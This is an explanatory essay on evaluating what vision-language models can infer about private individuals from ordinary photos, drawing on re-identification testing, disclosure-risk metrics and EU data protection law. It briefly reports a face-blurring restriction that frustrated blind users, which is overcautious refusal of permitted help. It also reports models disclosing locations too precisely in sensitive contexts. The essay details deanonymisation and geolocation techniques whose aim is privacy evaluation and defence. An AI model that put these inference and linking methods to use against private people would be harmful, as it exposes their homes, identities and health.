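# Measuring what vision-language models can infer about private individuals from ordinary photos and posts

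## What is being measured when a model draws conclusions about a person from an ordinary photo?

A vision-language model (VLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes images and text as input and answers in text. These models can often work out from an uncaptioned holiday photo where the photographer stood, or make a fair guess at the photographer's age or income. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to measure how well models infer such things about people who are not famous, using methods that borrow a good deal from older work on anonymised datasets. The measurement is easy to get wrong, mostly because a model can reach a correct answer about a person in several quite different ways.

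*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of a dormitory room photo, the sort a student might post on Reddit to ask how to arrange the furniture. No person is visible, but a football team's logo hangs on the wall. The researchers gave the photo to GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model with image input. It recognised the logo of the Green Bay Packers, a Wisconsin team, and concluded that the occupant probably lives in Wisconsin.

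The conclusion is reasonable but could easily be wrong, since Packers fans live all over the United States. The researchers describe it as a high probability that the student lives, or has lived, in Wisconsin. Still, it is a conclusion about a real person, who presumably thought the picture gave nothing away, and the word "Wisconsin" appears nowhere in the room.

### Reading, inferring, recalling, looking up

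A model can reach the same answer by perception, inference, recall or lookup, depending on the photo, its training data and its tools. If an envelope on the desk shows a Wisconsin address, a model that answers "Wisconsin" only has to read it, which is perception. The logo case is inference, because the home state is not in the picture and the model gets to it by combining what is there with what it has learned about football teams. If the occupant is a famous video streamer whose room appears in thousands of screenshots online, the model may answer "Wisconsin" because its training data contained that room next to that person's biography. This is recall, and the logo may have played no part in it. If the model uses a search tool to find the same photo on an account in the student's real name and takes the home state from there, it is doing lookup.

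A model can reach the same answer by reading, inference, recall or lookup, but the remedies differ. The student can stop a model from reading the envelope by turning it over. Inference is much harder to prevent, because taking down the logo still leaves the view from the window and the shape of the wall sockets. Recall depends on what a company put into its training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that GPT-4 could recognise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few images online, so recall does not expose most people. Lookup depends on what else is on the web, and a model without search cannot do it.

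Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) shows one way to tell the routes apart, though it describes a test on text, not photos. Researchers asked models to find the homes of Twitter users from a week of their posts, using a collection of location-tagged tweets that had been public since 2010. The tags, hidden from the models, supplied the ground truth, the verified correct answer used to score a guess. For a control baseline, the success rate a guesser reaches without the target person's own input, the researchers always guessed New York City, where many of the users lived. To check for recall, they gave the models 185 users' pseudonyms and no posts. No model beat the New York guess with pseudonyms alone. That is decent evidence against memorisation, though the check would miss a model that had seen the same tweets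 elsewhere under the users' original handles.

The models in that test could also search the web, so a single answer could combine reading, inference and lookup. One user had written a memorial post for a grandmother that included her surname. Two models read the surname, searched genealogy or surname records for it, and wrongly settled on a place 87 to 95 km from the user's home. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a related problem in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They built agents that identify pseudonymous writers through web search, and could not easily separate what the model contributed from what the search engine did.

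An app can also get a location right without using the person's photo or the web. When the programmer Simon Willison tried out photo location in April 2025, he found that Google's Gemini app cited his own current location, which the app had supplied to the model. When he instead sent a photo to a Gemini model through its programming interface, it confidently named a restaurant patio in the wrong town. An evaluator who tests an app from the place where the photos were taken can therefore record a very good score even if the model infers nothing from the photos.

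### How a model gets from pixels to Wisconsin

A VLM's image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, typically divides the photo into small patches and converts them into a sequence of numerical vectors called tokens. The words of the user's question become tokens too. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, then processes all the tokens together and produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time.

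The model makes these inferences from general knowledge, not from anything specific to privacy. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document released with the model, describes how the company first trained it to predict the next word across a large collection of text and images, mostly from the internet, and then adjusted it using human preferences. Predicting text well requires knowing a huge number of ordinary facts, including which towns have which teams and which countries paint their road markings yellow. The model learned to link the logo to Wisconsin from pages that had nothing to do with this student. Older systems for recognising human attributes needed labelled training pictures for each attribute, so somebody had to decide in advance to build an age-guesser, whereas a VLM's user can simply ask it how old someone looks.

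This also makes the ability hard to remove. OpenAI treated skill at working out where photos were taken as a sign of world knowledge, and Tömekçe and colleagues noticed that models ranked in much the same order on their privacy test as on a general test of visual reasoning. A developer who wants a model that understands pictures will get one that can also draw conclusions about a person from a photo of their dormitory room.

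Early VLMs were weak on fine detail because they processed images at limited resolution. Tömekçe and colleagues worked around this by letting the model request enlargements. In one of their examples, GPT-4V finds a document too small to read in a photo of a kitchen and gives the coordinates of the region to enlarge. A program crops the photo there and sends back the enlargement, which shows that the document is a Colorado state tax filing. Newer models crop and zoom on their own. Willison watched OpenAI's o3 do so 25 times on a single photo, which he found "a little performative".

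### Innocuous photos and private people

An innocuous input is a photo, video or post that somebody shared for an ordinary purpose, with no location metadata and with the fact under test neither written nor spoken in it. The Colorado kitchen photo was shared for an ordinary purpose, but whether it meets the last condition depends on which fact the evaluator is testing. It is not innocuous for the owner's state of residence, since anyone who enlarges the form can read the answer, but it may well be for the owner's marital status. The label therefore applies to a photo and a fact together.

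The most common form of this problem is a legible address label on a parcel in the corner of a living room. The person who posted the photo did not notice the label or mean to publish an address. But counting the model's answer as inference would be wrong, because the model only read the label. Excluding such photos from a study would miss a real exposure, since people do post them. It makes sense to keep them and report them separately, classifying an item as a test of perception if a person with the full-resolution file could read the fact.

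Here, a private individual is a person who is not a public figure and whose details a model is unlikely to have learned by name in training. Usually both conditions hold or neither does, but a shopkeeper known to a whole town may meet only the first. Her face may be on the shop's website, and her name in fifty customer reviews and a local newspaper profile, so a model that names her from a photo of the shopfront may be recalling that material. To check, an evaluator can ask the model about the shop and its owner without supplying a photo. If the model identifies her, she is an unsuitable test subject for inference, whatever her legal status. If it gives no answer, the check is inconclusive, because the model may have learned about her but decline to answer.

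OpenAI faced the same boundary in 2023 when it tested person identification on celebrities, public servants and politicians, "semi-private" people and private people. For the last two groups it used photos of employees, which was convenient and avoided the consent problem. But people who work at a well-known technology company are probably more visible online than most, so they are an imperfect stand-in for the student in the dormitory.

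### Location, identity, attributes

Evaluators test for three kinds of fact. Location covers where somebody took a photo and where that person lives, though a beach photo may reveal the first but not the second. Identity means connecting the photo or account to a particular real person. Sensitive attributes are other facts a person might not want known, such as age, income or health.

Each makes the others easier to get. Wisconsin plus "student" plus a course textbook on the shelf cuts the list of possible occupants from hundreds of millions to perhaps a few hundred, and a search tool can do something with a few hundred. In the other direction, a name opens up a home address and an employer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPriv*, a set of test questions that they put to more than 50 VLMs, include chains of this kind, for instance from a face to a location to an identity. They also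 write the idea down formally. A function Φ takes an input x and returns the set of private attributes that the model extracts from it. A second function Ψ takes those attributes, together with contextual reasoning, and returns either a person or nothing. The risk is then

R(x) = λ if Ψ(Φ(x)) = i\*, and ε otherwise,

where i\* is the person in question and ε is far smaller than λ. In words, loose attributes do little harm until somebody can attach them to the right individual.

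The formula fits a stranger's anonymous photo, but it fits less well when the photo is on an account in the owner's real name. The account already identifies the person, so all of the harm comes from the inferred illness or income. The formula also leaves out the effects of an early mistake in a chain of inferences. If the student in the dormitory room grew up in Texas and merely likes the Packers, the model searches the wrong state in every later step and may identify the wrong student, who is then harmed.

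Another difficulty with attributes is what OpenAI calls ungrounded inference, a conclusion that nothing in the image or text justifies. OpenAI's examples include asking "what job does she have?" about a picture of a woman, where any answer would mostly reflect stereotype. The Packers logo is at least evidence. Many guesses about income fall between these cases, and a guess based on stereotype is sometimes right.

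### The price of a detective

A patient human investigator could have done all this. Tömekçe and colleagues note that a person could recognise the logo in their example, or search for it. But nobody would do so for the billions of photos that people post, and much privacy depended on that.

Lawyers argued before AI researchers did that the difficulty of surveillance protects privacy. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, draw on a 2012 case in which the US Supreme Court considered whether police could track a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". The legal scholar Harry Surden had earlier called such protections structural privacy rights, which no one legislated and which a new technology can suddenly remove.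 Bankston and Soltani estimated that following a car covertly with five other cars cost about $275 an hour, while tracking it with a GPS device for 28 days cost $0.36 an hour. They proposed that a surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy once it costs a tenth or less of what the older technique did.

Their calculations left out the cost of reviewing and using the information afterwards, which was a reasonable simplification in 2014. But a VLM replaces exactly that labour. The photos are already public, so the main expense was having someone look at them.

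Tömekçe and colleagues estimate that labelling their test photos by hand took about 40 hours and cost $1,400 at their institution's rates. GPT-4V answered questions about the same photos in five minutes for $12, and got 77.6% right. That makes the model about 117 times cheaper, far past the tenfold threshold. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the labellers had to work out which facts each photo revealed, while the model only answered questions the labellers had already found answerable. Correcting for that would shrink the gap, but probably not to less than tenfold.

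Later work on text reaches a similar conclusion. Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 per profile on their identification agents. They argue that the models use the same signals a skilled investigator would, but at a lower price. They say this removes what they call practical obscurity, the protection people have when finding them is possible but not worth the trouble. Anthropic's researchers make the same point about intelligence work, writing that what protects people is often "not secrecy so much as cost". In one of their simulations, a model took about 11 minutes to assess a body of posts that a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read.

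Locating a photo also used to take skill. *GEO-Detective* (2026), which presents an agent that locates photos with tools such as reverse image search, notes that the early methods needed expert effort and that ordinary users can now get accurate results. An evaluation that only tests whether a model beats the best human expert will therefore miss most of the change, because no expert was going to investigate someone like the student in the dormitory.

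### Why nobody can simply switch it off

Many people have good reasons to ask where a photo was taken or who and what is in it. *Nowhere to Hide?*, a 2026 report by the campaigning organisation Privacy International, is mostly about the dangers, but it acknowledges that locating images can help investigative journalists. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, by Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, lists disaster response and geography teaching among the benefits. In 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model became known for locating photos, the company pointed to accessibility and emergency response and said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, according to PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025). A model refuses when it gives no answer because it treats the request as improper,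 and abstains when it gives none because the evidence is too weak.

A broad restriction on describing faces has already caused problems for blind users. In 2023 Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with little or no sight, tested an assistant built on GPT-4, and by that September 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 image descriptions a day. For privacy reasons, OpenAI's system sometimes blurred faces or did not describe them. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) called the result "frustrating and disappointing" for people who wanted only the information a sighted person gets by looking around, and stressed that users were not asking for names. OpenAI then began designing a version that would describe faces without identifying anyone.

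That compromise works because describing and naming are different requests. With location, the request is often the same whatever its purpose. A reporter checking a photo from a war zone and a man looking for his former partner can both type "where is this?", and the difference lies in the picture and the circumstances. Yang et al. (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, tested whether models recognize that difference. Contextual integrity is the idea that the norms of a setting decide whether sharing a piece of information is appropriate. They gave 14 leading VLMs real photos and compared how precisely each model disclosed the location with how precise people thought it should be. The models often disclosed too much in sensitive contexts.

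## What do tests for re-identifying people in released data offer an evaluator?

Hospitals, statistical offices and technology companies have long wanted to share data about people without exposing them, but have sometimes badly misjudged the risk. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries from around 650,000 users, replacing each user's identifier with a pseudonym. Journalists identified one of the users from her searches. D'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, recall the case before testing a much better protected set of search logs.

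Specialists in this field estimate disclosure risk, the chance that somebody learns something about a person from released data. They commonly split it in two:

R = P(A) × P(D|A)

P(A) is the chance that someone tries to re-identify people in the data, and P(D|A) is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The organisation releasing the data can lower P(A) by restricting who gets access and P(D|A) by blurring the data. An evaluation of a VLM measures only P(D|A), not how many other people would make an attempt, because the researchers always make one.

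### Three ways to lose anonymity

In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU privacy regulators, set out three criteria for judging whether a dataset is anonymous: singling out, linkability and inference. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from its successor, the European Data Protection Board, renames them No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that passes all three can safely be considered anonymous. If it fails one, the assessor has to look further before deciding.

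Singling out means isolating one person in a group, even without a name. The EDPB's example is live CCTV of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. A VLM can single out a bather in a photo of a crowded beach if a user gives it a description that fits only that person. The EDPB would count that bather as identified, because anyone who can tell a person apart from others can treat that person differently.

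The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* that "No Singling Out" has been renamed "No Record Isolation". The change matters a good deal for photos. A record is isolated if no other record has the same combination of values. Nearly every photo is unique in that sense, but a photo of an unmade bed usually points to nobody. Singling out a person also requires getting from the unique record to a human being, and D'Entremont and colleagues find the draft ambiguous about how far an intruder must get. It may be enough that the record is unique in the whole population, or the intruder may also need realistic access to information that links it to someone.

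Linkability is the ability to tell that two records belong to the same person. Suppose a woman posts recipes under her own name and writes about her divorce on an anonymous account, and photos on both accounts show the same cracked blue tile behind the sink. A model that matches the tile links her name to the divorce. The EDPB expects data to pass the linkability criterion when nobody has recorded similar information about the person elsewhere, but other records of a person's kitchen usually exist.

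The EDPB counts an inference only if it is specific and meaningful. A specific inference concerns one identified or identifiable person. A meaningful one can also affect that person's rights or interests, and it depends on the data rather than general knowledge. Somebody might infer from "green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but the statement contains nothing about Connor. By contrast, if a photo from a named person's account shows a blood glucose meter on the table, a model that suggests diabetes in the household is relying on the photo. One check the EDPB proposes is whether the inference still works without the person's records. An evaluator can do much the same by asking the model the same question with and without the photo. Anonymeter, a tool that scores synthetic datasets on the three criteria, also uses a control baseline.

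### The motivated intruder

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends asking whether a "motivated intruder" would succeed in identifying a person whose data went into the anonymised information. As d'Entremont and colleagues summarise its guidance, this intruder is reasonably competent but has no specialist knowledge and commits no crimes. They may use the internet, libraries and public documents, and may ask people who know more about the target. When an organisation releases data only to a defined group, the ICO considers that group's knowledge and technical means. It recommends assuming a stronger intruder for valuable data.

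Working out where a photo was taken no longer takes specialist knowledge, so the intruder in a VLM evaluation should have a current model. The ICO's intruder also asks other people for information. A test that scores a model's answer to a single photo omits this step, so it can miss cases in which a model supplies a short list of candidates and a person identifies the right one.

The information an intruder already has can matter more than skill. D'Entremont and colleagues describe a test for the UK's Office for National Statistics in which researchers tried to find 50 respondents to a labour survey. They correctly matched 6 using open information and 12 after adding commercial data, at a cost of about £13 per target. In a later test on outputs from the 2021 census, 30 members of the office's staff made 81 identification claims, of which 40 were right, but 59 of the 81 claims were about their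 own family and friends.

### A stalker, a curious stranger and a mass profiler

Specialists in health data usually assume one of three attackers, called the prosecutor, the journalist and the marketer. Suppose a hospital releases records of 100 patients from a town of 1,000 people, giving only age, sex and district. Anna's age, sex and district match 5 of the records and 50 people in the town.

- The **prosecutor** knows that Anna is among the patients and wants her record. A random pick from the 5 has a one in five chance of being right.
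- The **journalist** does not know who is in the data and wants to name any one patient, perhaps to embarrass the hospital. For one of those 5 records there are 50 candidates, so the chance is one in 50.
- The **marketer** wants to name as many patients as possible and tolerates mistakes. If the records fall into 20 groups of identical entries, and the marketer has a list of exactly those 100 patients, random matching gets one right per group on average, or 20% overall.

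These chances depend on group size, which is the idea behind k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if each person in it shares their combination with at least k-1 others.

A stalker is closest to the prosecutor, since he has one person in mind and often a photo he knows is hers. He usually knows her name too and wants to find out where she lives now, so a re-identification score is a poor measure of the danger to her. An evaluator would instead test how well the model infers location and attributes when given the background knowledge a former partner would have. Average accuracy is misleading, because a model that fails on most photos may still locate the few people whose homes are distinctive. Disclosure specialists therefore report the risk to the most exposed person as well as the average risk.

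The curious stranger, who sees a photo and wonders who took it, faces a very large pool of candidates, as the journalist does. But the journalist can pick the record that is easiest to identify, while the stranger starts with whichever photo caught their eye, so a random sample of photos better represents the stranger's case.

For a mass profiler, such as a marketer processing a million accounts, the useful figures are precision, recall and cost per correct identification. A profiler selling advertising can tolerate many errors, though the people wrongly profiled may object to them.

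### Looking for 98,501 people in Google's search logs

D'Entremont and colleagues carried out their test under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which obliges Alphabet, Google's parent company, to anonymise search data and share it with rival search engines. In July 2026 the European Commission specified that Alphabet must remove account, device and network identifiers and give the time of each search only to the day. It also required Alphabet to drop any query containing a name or similar term unless more than 50 signed-in users searched for that term over the previous 13 months. Alphabet may give location only by region, and each combination of day, language, region and device must cover at least 1,000 signed-in users. It must split search histories into fragments of at most three related queries.

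Between 19 October and 9 November 2026, a team of six worked on six months of this data from six countries. For most of the test, they started by building profiles of 98,501 named people who had been in a known region in a known week. They used conference programmes, sports events and other public sources, partly gathered by language models, and included details such as employer, languages, hometown and hobbies. Google's Gemini then looked for fragments of the data that fitted the profiles. For example, someone at a conference in one region who searches for library opening hours in a small town elsewhere gives a decent clue to their identity. The team sent its suspected matches to Alphabet, which checked them against the names on the accounts and returned only totals, so the researchers never learned which people they had found.

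The team submitted 1,972 suspected matches. Alphabet confirmed 93, rejected 1,118, and could not settle the other 761, often because the searcher had not signed in. The confirmed matches were 4.7% of the submissions and 0.094% of the people targeted. Had the team counted every suspected match as a success, it would have reported a rate of 2.0%, about twenty times the verified rate. An evaluator could easily make the same mistake with a VLM that names a town or a person for every photo.

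When a person reviewed Gemini's proposals, 11.3% of the matches that Alphabet could confirm or rule out were right, but the team found only 0.045% of its targets. When the model worked alone, precision fell to 5.2% and the share of targets found rose to 0.122%. A mass profiler might well prefer the unreviewed version. The two groups of targets were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

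The work took 283 hours, or about three hours per confirmed match. At average EU labour costs, each match cost roughly €105, leaving out Gemini's fees and Alphabet's checking. The researchers doubt that this would deter anyone, but they judged the risk of identification insignificant because 0.094% is well below the 0.47% threshold they had derived from existing standards. In setting it, they assumed five independent teams of attackers and allowed for the protection from contracts and audits that will bind the recipients. But if every unsettled match were right, the rate would be 0.867%, which is above the threshold. Even at 0.094%, an attacker who targeted a million similar people would find about 940 of them.

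Some of the test's limits lower the result and others raise it. An ethics board ruled out attacks on friends and family, the kind that made up most of the census claims, but conference speakers have more public information about them than most people do. Alphabet paid for the study, supplied the data and judged the matches, although it did not choose the attacks. The researchers also tried starting from a search fragment and working towards a name, but they spent only 32 hours on it and produced two suspected matches, too few for Alphabet to check under the agreed procedure. Someone holding an anonymous photo works in that direction, so the 0.094% is very weak evidence of what a curious stranger could do.

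### What changes when the test subject is a model

Most parts of such a test have a counterpart in the evaluation of a VLM.

| Testing a released dataset | Testing a VLM | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Released record | Photo, video or post | There are no fixed columns, so nobody can list beforehand which details will help |
| Auxiliary information | The model's world knowledge, plus web search | Every user has a great deal of it from the start |
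| Intruder | A user together with a model | The user needs much less skill |
| One-off release | Unlimited queries | A user can ask again, add photos or return when a better model appears |
| Contracts and audits that bind the recipient | The provider's refusals, usage rules and monitoring | They cover only that provider's users |
| Original data, against which the owner can check a match | Answers that the evaluator has to collect and verify | Often nobody holds the full set of correct answers |

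Tests on a dataset offer a kind of protection that tests on a VLM can't, because the dataset's owner can fix any problems before releasing it. When Alphabet tried an attack on the Commission's draft measures, its testers reported identifying several people in a week of Irish data in under two hours. The Commission disputed how realistic this was, but tightened the rules by raising the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000. No one has that control over the photos given to a VLM, because millions of people have already posted them publicly and a user can choose any of them. A developer whose model is too good at locating kitchens can change that model, but not the photos or other companies' models.

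This also limits what a result covers. The search test used the same kind of records that Alphabet's rivals will receive, whereas a VLM's score applies only to the kinds of photos the evaluator chose. A model that infers little from photos of bedrooms may infer a lot from photos of balconies. The score also goes out of date, because a photo posted in 2015 can be analysed with every model released since. The EDPB recommends that holders of anonymised data reassess the risk periodically for the same reason, but a person with an old photo album online is unlikely to do that.

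The threshold does not transfer either, because the 0.47% depends on enforceable controls over the recipients of the data, and a stranger looking at a public photo is not bound by any contract.

In another of the EDPB's examples, somebody infers salaries across a large organisation and gets one right, but has no way of knowing whose it is. The EDPB does not count the technique as effective, because nobody can act on the result with enough confidence. The 93 correct matches in the search test were similarly hard to pick out among 1,972. A VLM's guesses may be easier to check, since a user can often look at a guessed place. An evaluator should therefore record whether a user could tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

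### When the law counts a person as identifiable

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an "identified or identifiable" person. Under recital 26, one of its explanatory passages, an assessor has to consider the means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, given objective factors such as cost, time and the available technology. As the European Data Protection Board reads the EU Court of Justice's case law, a means does not count as reasonably likely if the law prohibits it, if it is impossible in practice, or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The chance of identification has to be insignificant in reality, but it does not have to be zero.

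VLM evaluations help assessors judge whether identifying someone would take disproportionate effort. The dormitory photo shows no person and no name, and ten years ago a lawyer could have argued that nobody would spend days finding its owner. That argument is weaker now that models have made such searches easy. The EDPB expects AI agents to cut the time and cost further, and it tells assessors to allow for foreseeable technology. It also warns them against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, and against treating a contractual ban as a legal one. By that reasoning, a provider's terms of use would not by themselves rule out its model as a likely means of identification.

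Whether information counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025, concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The agency had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms. The Court accepted that such comments are not automatically personal data for every recipient. But the agency could identify the commenters when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them who would receive their data.

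Almost anybody can be the recipient of a public photo. In *OC v Commission*, an earlier case about a press release, the Court took the viewpoint of investigative journalists because the release was meant for journalists. A public post can reach journalists and anyone with a VLM, so whether a photo of an empty room is personal data may depend on the most capable person likely to look at it.

The EU may yet change its definition of personal data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* reports that it would add three sentences to the GDPR's definition. Essentially, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The EDPB and the member states objected. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*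 reports that the member states' negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position, and the *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by its members. On 19 November 2026 a coalition that includes the French human rights league LDH was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*.

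The existing definition therefore still applies. The Commission's version would probably matter less for photos than for hospital records anyway, since an organisation with a capable VLM may have the means to identify people itself.

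## When does a correct guess reveal something about the person and not just the population?

Roughly nine people in ten are right-handed. A model that guesses "probably right-handed" from a photo of someone's bookshelf will usually be correct, but it would have guessed the same without the photo, so the photo revealed nothing about the owner's handedness. If another photo shows left-handed scissors on a desk and the model guesses "probably left-handed", the photo did reveal something about the person. A test that only counts correct answers gives these two guesses equal credit if both are correct.

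Privacy researchers faced this problem with published statistics long before VLMs existed. They found good ways to distinguish information about a person from information about the population, but they still argue about whether a pattern learned entirely from other people can violate someone's privacy.

### Can a study of smokers violate one smoker's privacy?

The best-known argument that it cannot comes from Cynthia Dwork, one of the computer scientists who developed differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what an analysis can reveal about any one participant. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, tells a parable about Mary, a smoker. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen whether or not her records were in the study, so the finding harmed her and her participation did not. (The finding also helps her, because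 she joins a programme to quit.) Differential privacy therefore limits only the effect of taking part. An analysis K, which includes some randomness, is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one person's row, and any set of results S,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, for example, Mary's participation can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so an insurer learns nearly the same things about her whether or not she takes part.

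Under an alternative definition from the statistician Tore Dalenius, which Cormode (2010) quotes in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, a disclosure occurs whenever a published statistic lets someone determine a person's details more accurately than they could without it. This definition is hard to accept because it implies that the smoking study disclosed something about every smoker alive.

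*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), by Dwork and nine other researchers, defends the narrower view in reply to a working paper by Kenny and colleagues on the US Census Bureau's new privacy system. Kenny and colleagues had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and neighbourhoods. They found that the predictions were about as accurate with the newly protected data as with the 2010 data, and concluded that the new system might not protect everybody's privacy. Dwork and colleagues replied that the system was supposed to preserve such patterns. In their view, the prediction describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity rather than the voter, and to think otherwise "is to define science to be a privacy attack". Their reason was that the prediction changes when a voter moves house or takes a new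 surname.

Cormode had already tested how much an attacker can learn about one person from such a relationship. Cormode used differentially private counts to build a simple classifier that predicted occupation and marital status in a survey of 30,718 adults. It was about as accurate for people whose records were not used to build it as for those whose records were. This is consistent with the guarantee of differential privacy, but for about a quarter of people the classifier predicted marital status with more than 80% confidence, and in some experiments these predictions were right 85% of the time. Cormode argues that an attacker who holds a confident belief about someone has no reason to care whether that person took part in the survey.

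The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff goes further in *Predictive privacy* (2023), arguing that predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will violates their privacy if it could lead to unequal treatment. Even a wrong prediction can be a violation, since a supermarket that mistakenly concludes from a customer's shopping that she is pregnant can still treat her differently. Mühlhoff also uses the example of a smoker, Alice. Statistics support the claim that smokers as a group get cancer more often, but treating Alice as a future cancer patient is a bet on a single case. Mühlhoff calls this leap from the group to the individual the prediction gap.

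The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since Dwork says the finding harms Mary. Even *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) acknowledges that such an inference "might feel like a privacy harm" to someone who did not know that a fact they made public correlated with one they wanted to keep private. The camps mostly disagree about whether the organisation holding the data should be held responsible for the harm. It probably should not, because deleting Mary's record would not help her.

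If Mary posts a photo of her balcony with a full ashtray on the table, a model can infer that she smokes and so has a raised risk of lung disease. The link between smoking and lung disease is public knowledge, but the photo is specific to Mary, and without it the model could only have given her the average risk. An evaluator can measure how much the photo improved the guess without settling what to call the result. Mühlhoff's objection still matters for the errors. If the ashtray belongs to Mary's brother, the model wrongly labels her a smoker, and a test that only rewards correct answers misses this, so evaluators need to count confident wrong answers separately.

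### How Anonymeter subtracts what anyone could have guessed

Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022) faced the same task with synthetic data, which are artificial records from a generator trained on real ones. Their *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* presents Anonymeter, which tests such data against the regulators' three criteria.

They split the real records into a training set and a control set, and train the generator on the training set only. The attacker holds all the synthetic records and knows a few true facts about each target. Suppose the attacker knows the target's age, sex and postcode, and wants to know how many heart attacks the target has had. Anonymeter then runs three attacks:

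1. In the main attack, the targets come from the training set. For each one, the attacker finds the synthetic record that is closest in age, sex and postcode, and copies its number of heart attacks.
2. In the random attack, the attacker ignores the records and picks a number at random from the possible values.
3. In the control attack, the attacker repeats the main attack on people from the control set, whom the generator never saw.

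Correct guesses in the control attack can only come from general patterns, such as older men having more heart attacks. If the same method works better on the training set, details of those particular people have leaked through the generator. Anonymeter reports the excess as

R = (r_main − r_control) / (1 − r_control),

where each r is the share of guesses that were right. The numerator is the attacker's extra success, and the denominator is the most extra success that a perfect attacker could have had. Giomi and colleagues give the example of 90 correct guesses out of 100 on the training set against 80 on the control set. That makes R = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

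The formula applies directly to a VLM if the control rate is a guesser's accuracy without the target's photo. R is then the model's gain over the control rate divided by the largest gain possible. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly against a 60% control has an R of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The same 80% against a 78% control gives 0.02/0.22, or about 0.09. With 2,000 guesses in each of two separate groups, the number Giomi and colleagues used, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 2.5 percentage points, so the 0.09 could be noise.

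R also reflects only the net change in correct guesses. Suppose the control gets 60 people in 100 right and the model gets 80. The photos may have corrected 20 wrong guesses and made no right ones wrong, or corrected 35 and made 15 right ones wrong. R is 0.5 in both cases, but in the second the photos exposed 35 people and misled the model about another 15. An evaluator with both sets of answers for each person can report both numbers.

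Giomi and colleagues built two safeguards into Anonymeter. If the main attack does no better than the random one, the tool marks the result as void instead of reporting zero risk, since the attacker may have been incompetent. A VLM evaluation needs the same rule, because a model that receives a corrupted image or refuses to answer will look harmless. They also excluded runs in which the control attack was right more than 90% of the time, because the main attack then has so little room to improve that chance can dominate the result. For instance, a rise from 97% to 99% gives R = 0.67. This exclusion removed about 22% of their inference results on a US census dataset and 7% on Texas hospital records.

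That second rule is poorly suited to evaluating VLMs. Most serious illnesses are rare, so answering "no" for everyone is right well over 90% of the time, and dropping questions about them would remove the ones people mind about most.

### People who differ from their neighbours

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025) found a better way to handle predictable answers. The Census Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from that census, many of them for single blocks. The researchers tried to work backwards from 34 of the published sets of tables to the individual records. This was trivial for one block in Yankton, South Dakota, where the tables show a single resident, a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, software searched for a set of people consistent with every published count.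 With ages grouped into 38 bands, only one set fitted in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people.

The researchers then matched the rebuilt records by block, sex and age to commercial databases of names and addresses, which let them attach a race and ethnicity to each name. When they checked the results against the confidential census responses, they were right overall for 41.2% of the people they matched. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity on each person's block would have been right for 45.9%. Critics had already pointed out that simple guessing did about as well.

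Abowd and colleagues give the example of a fictional Jane Doe in Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents identified as white in 2020. Anyone can infer with 96.7% confidence that she is white, even if she never filled in the census form. To find out what could be learned about particular people from the census tables, they asked what an attacker could have inferred without the target's own record. Rerunning the census without each resident in turn was not feasible, so they looked for people whose neighbours' data would lead an attacker to guess wrong.

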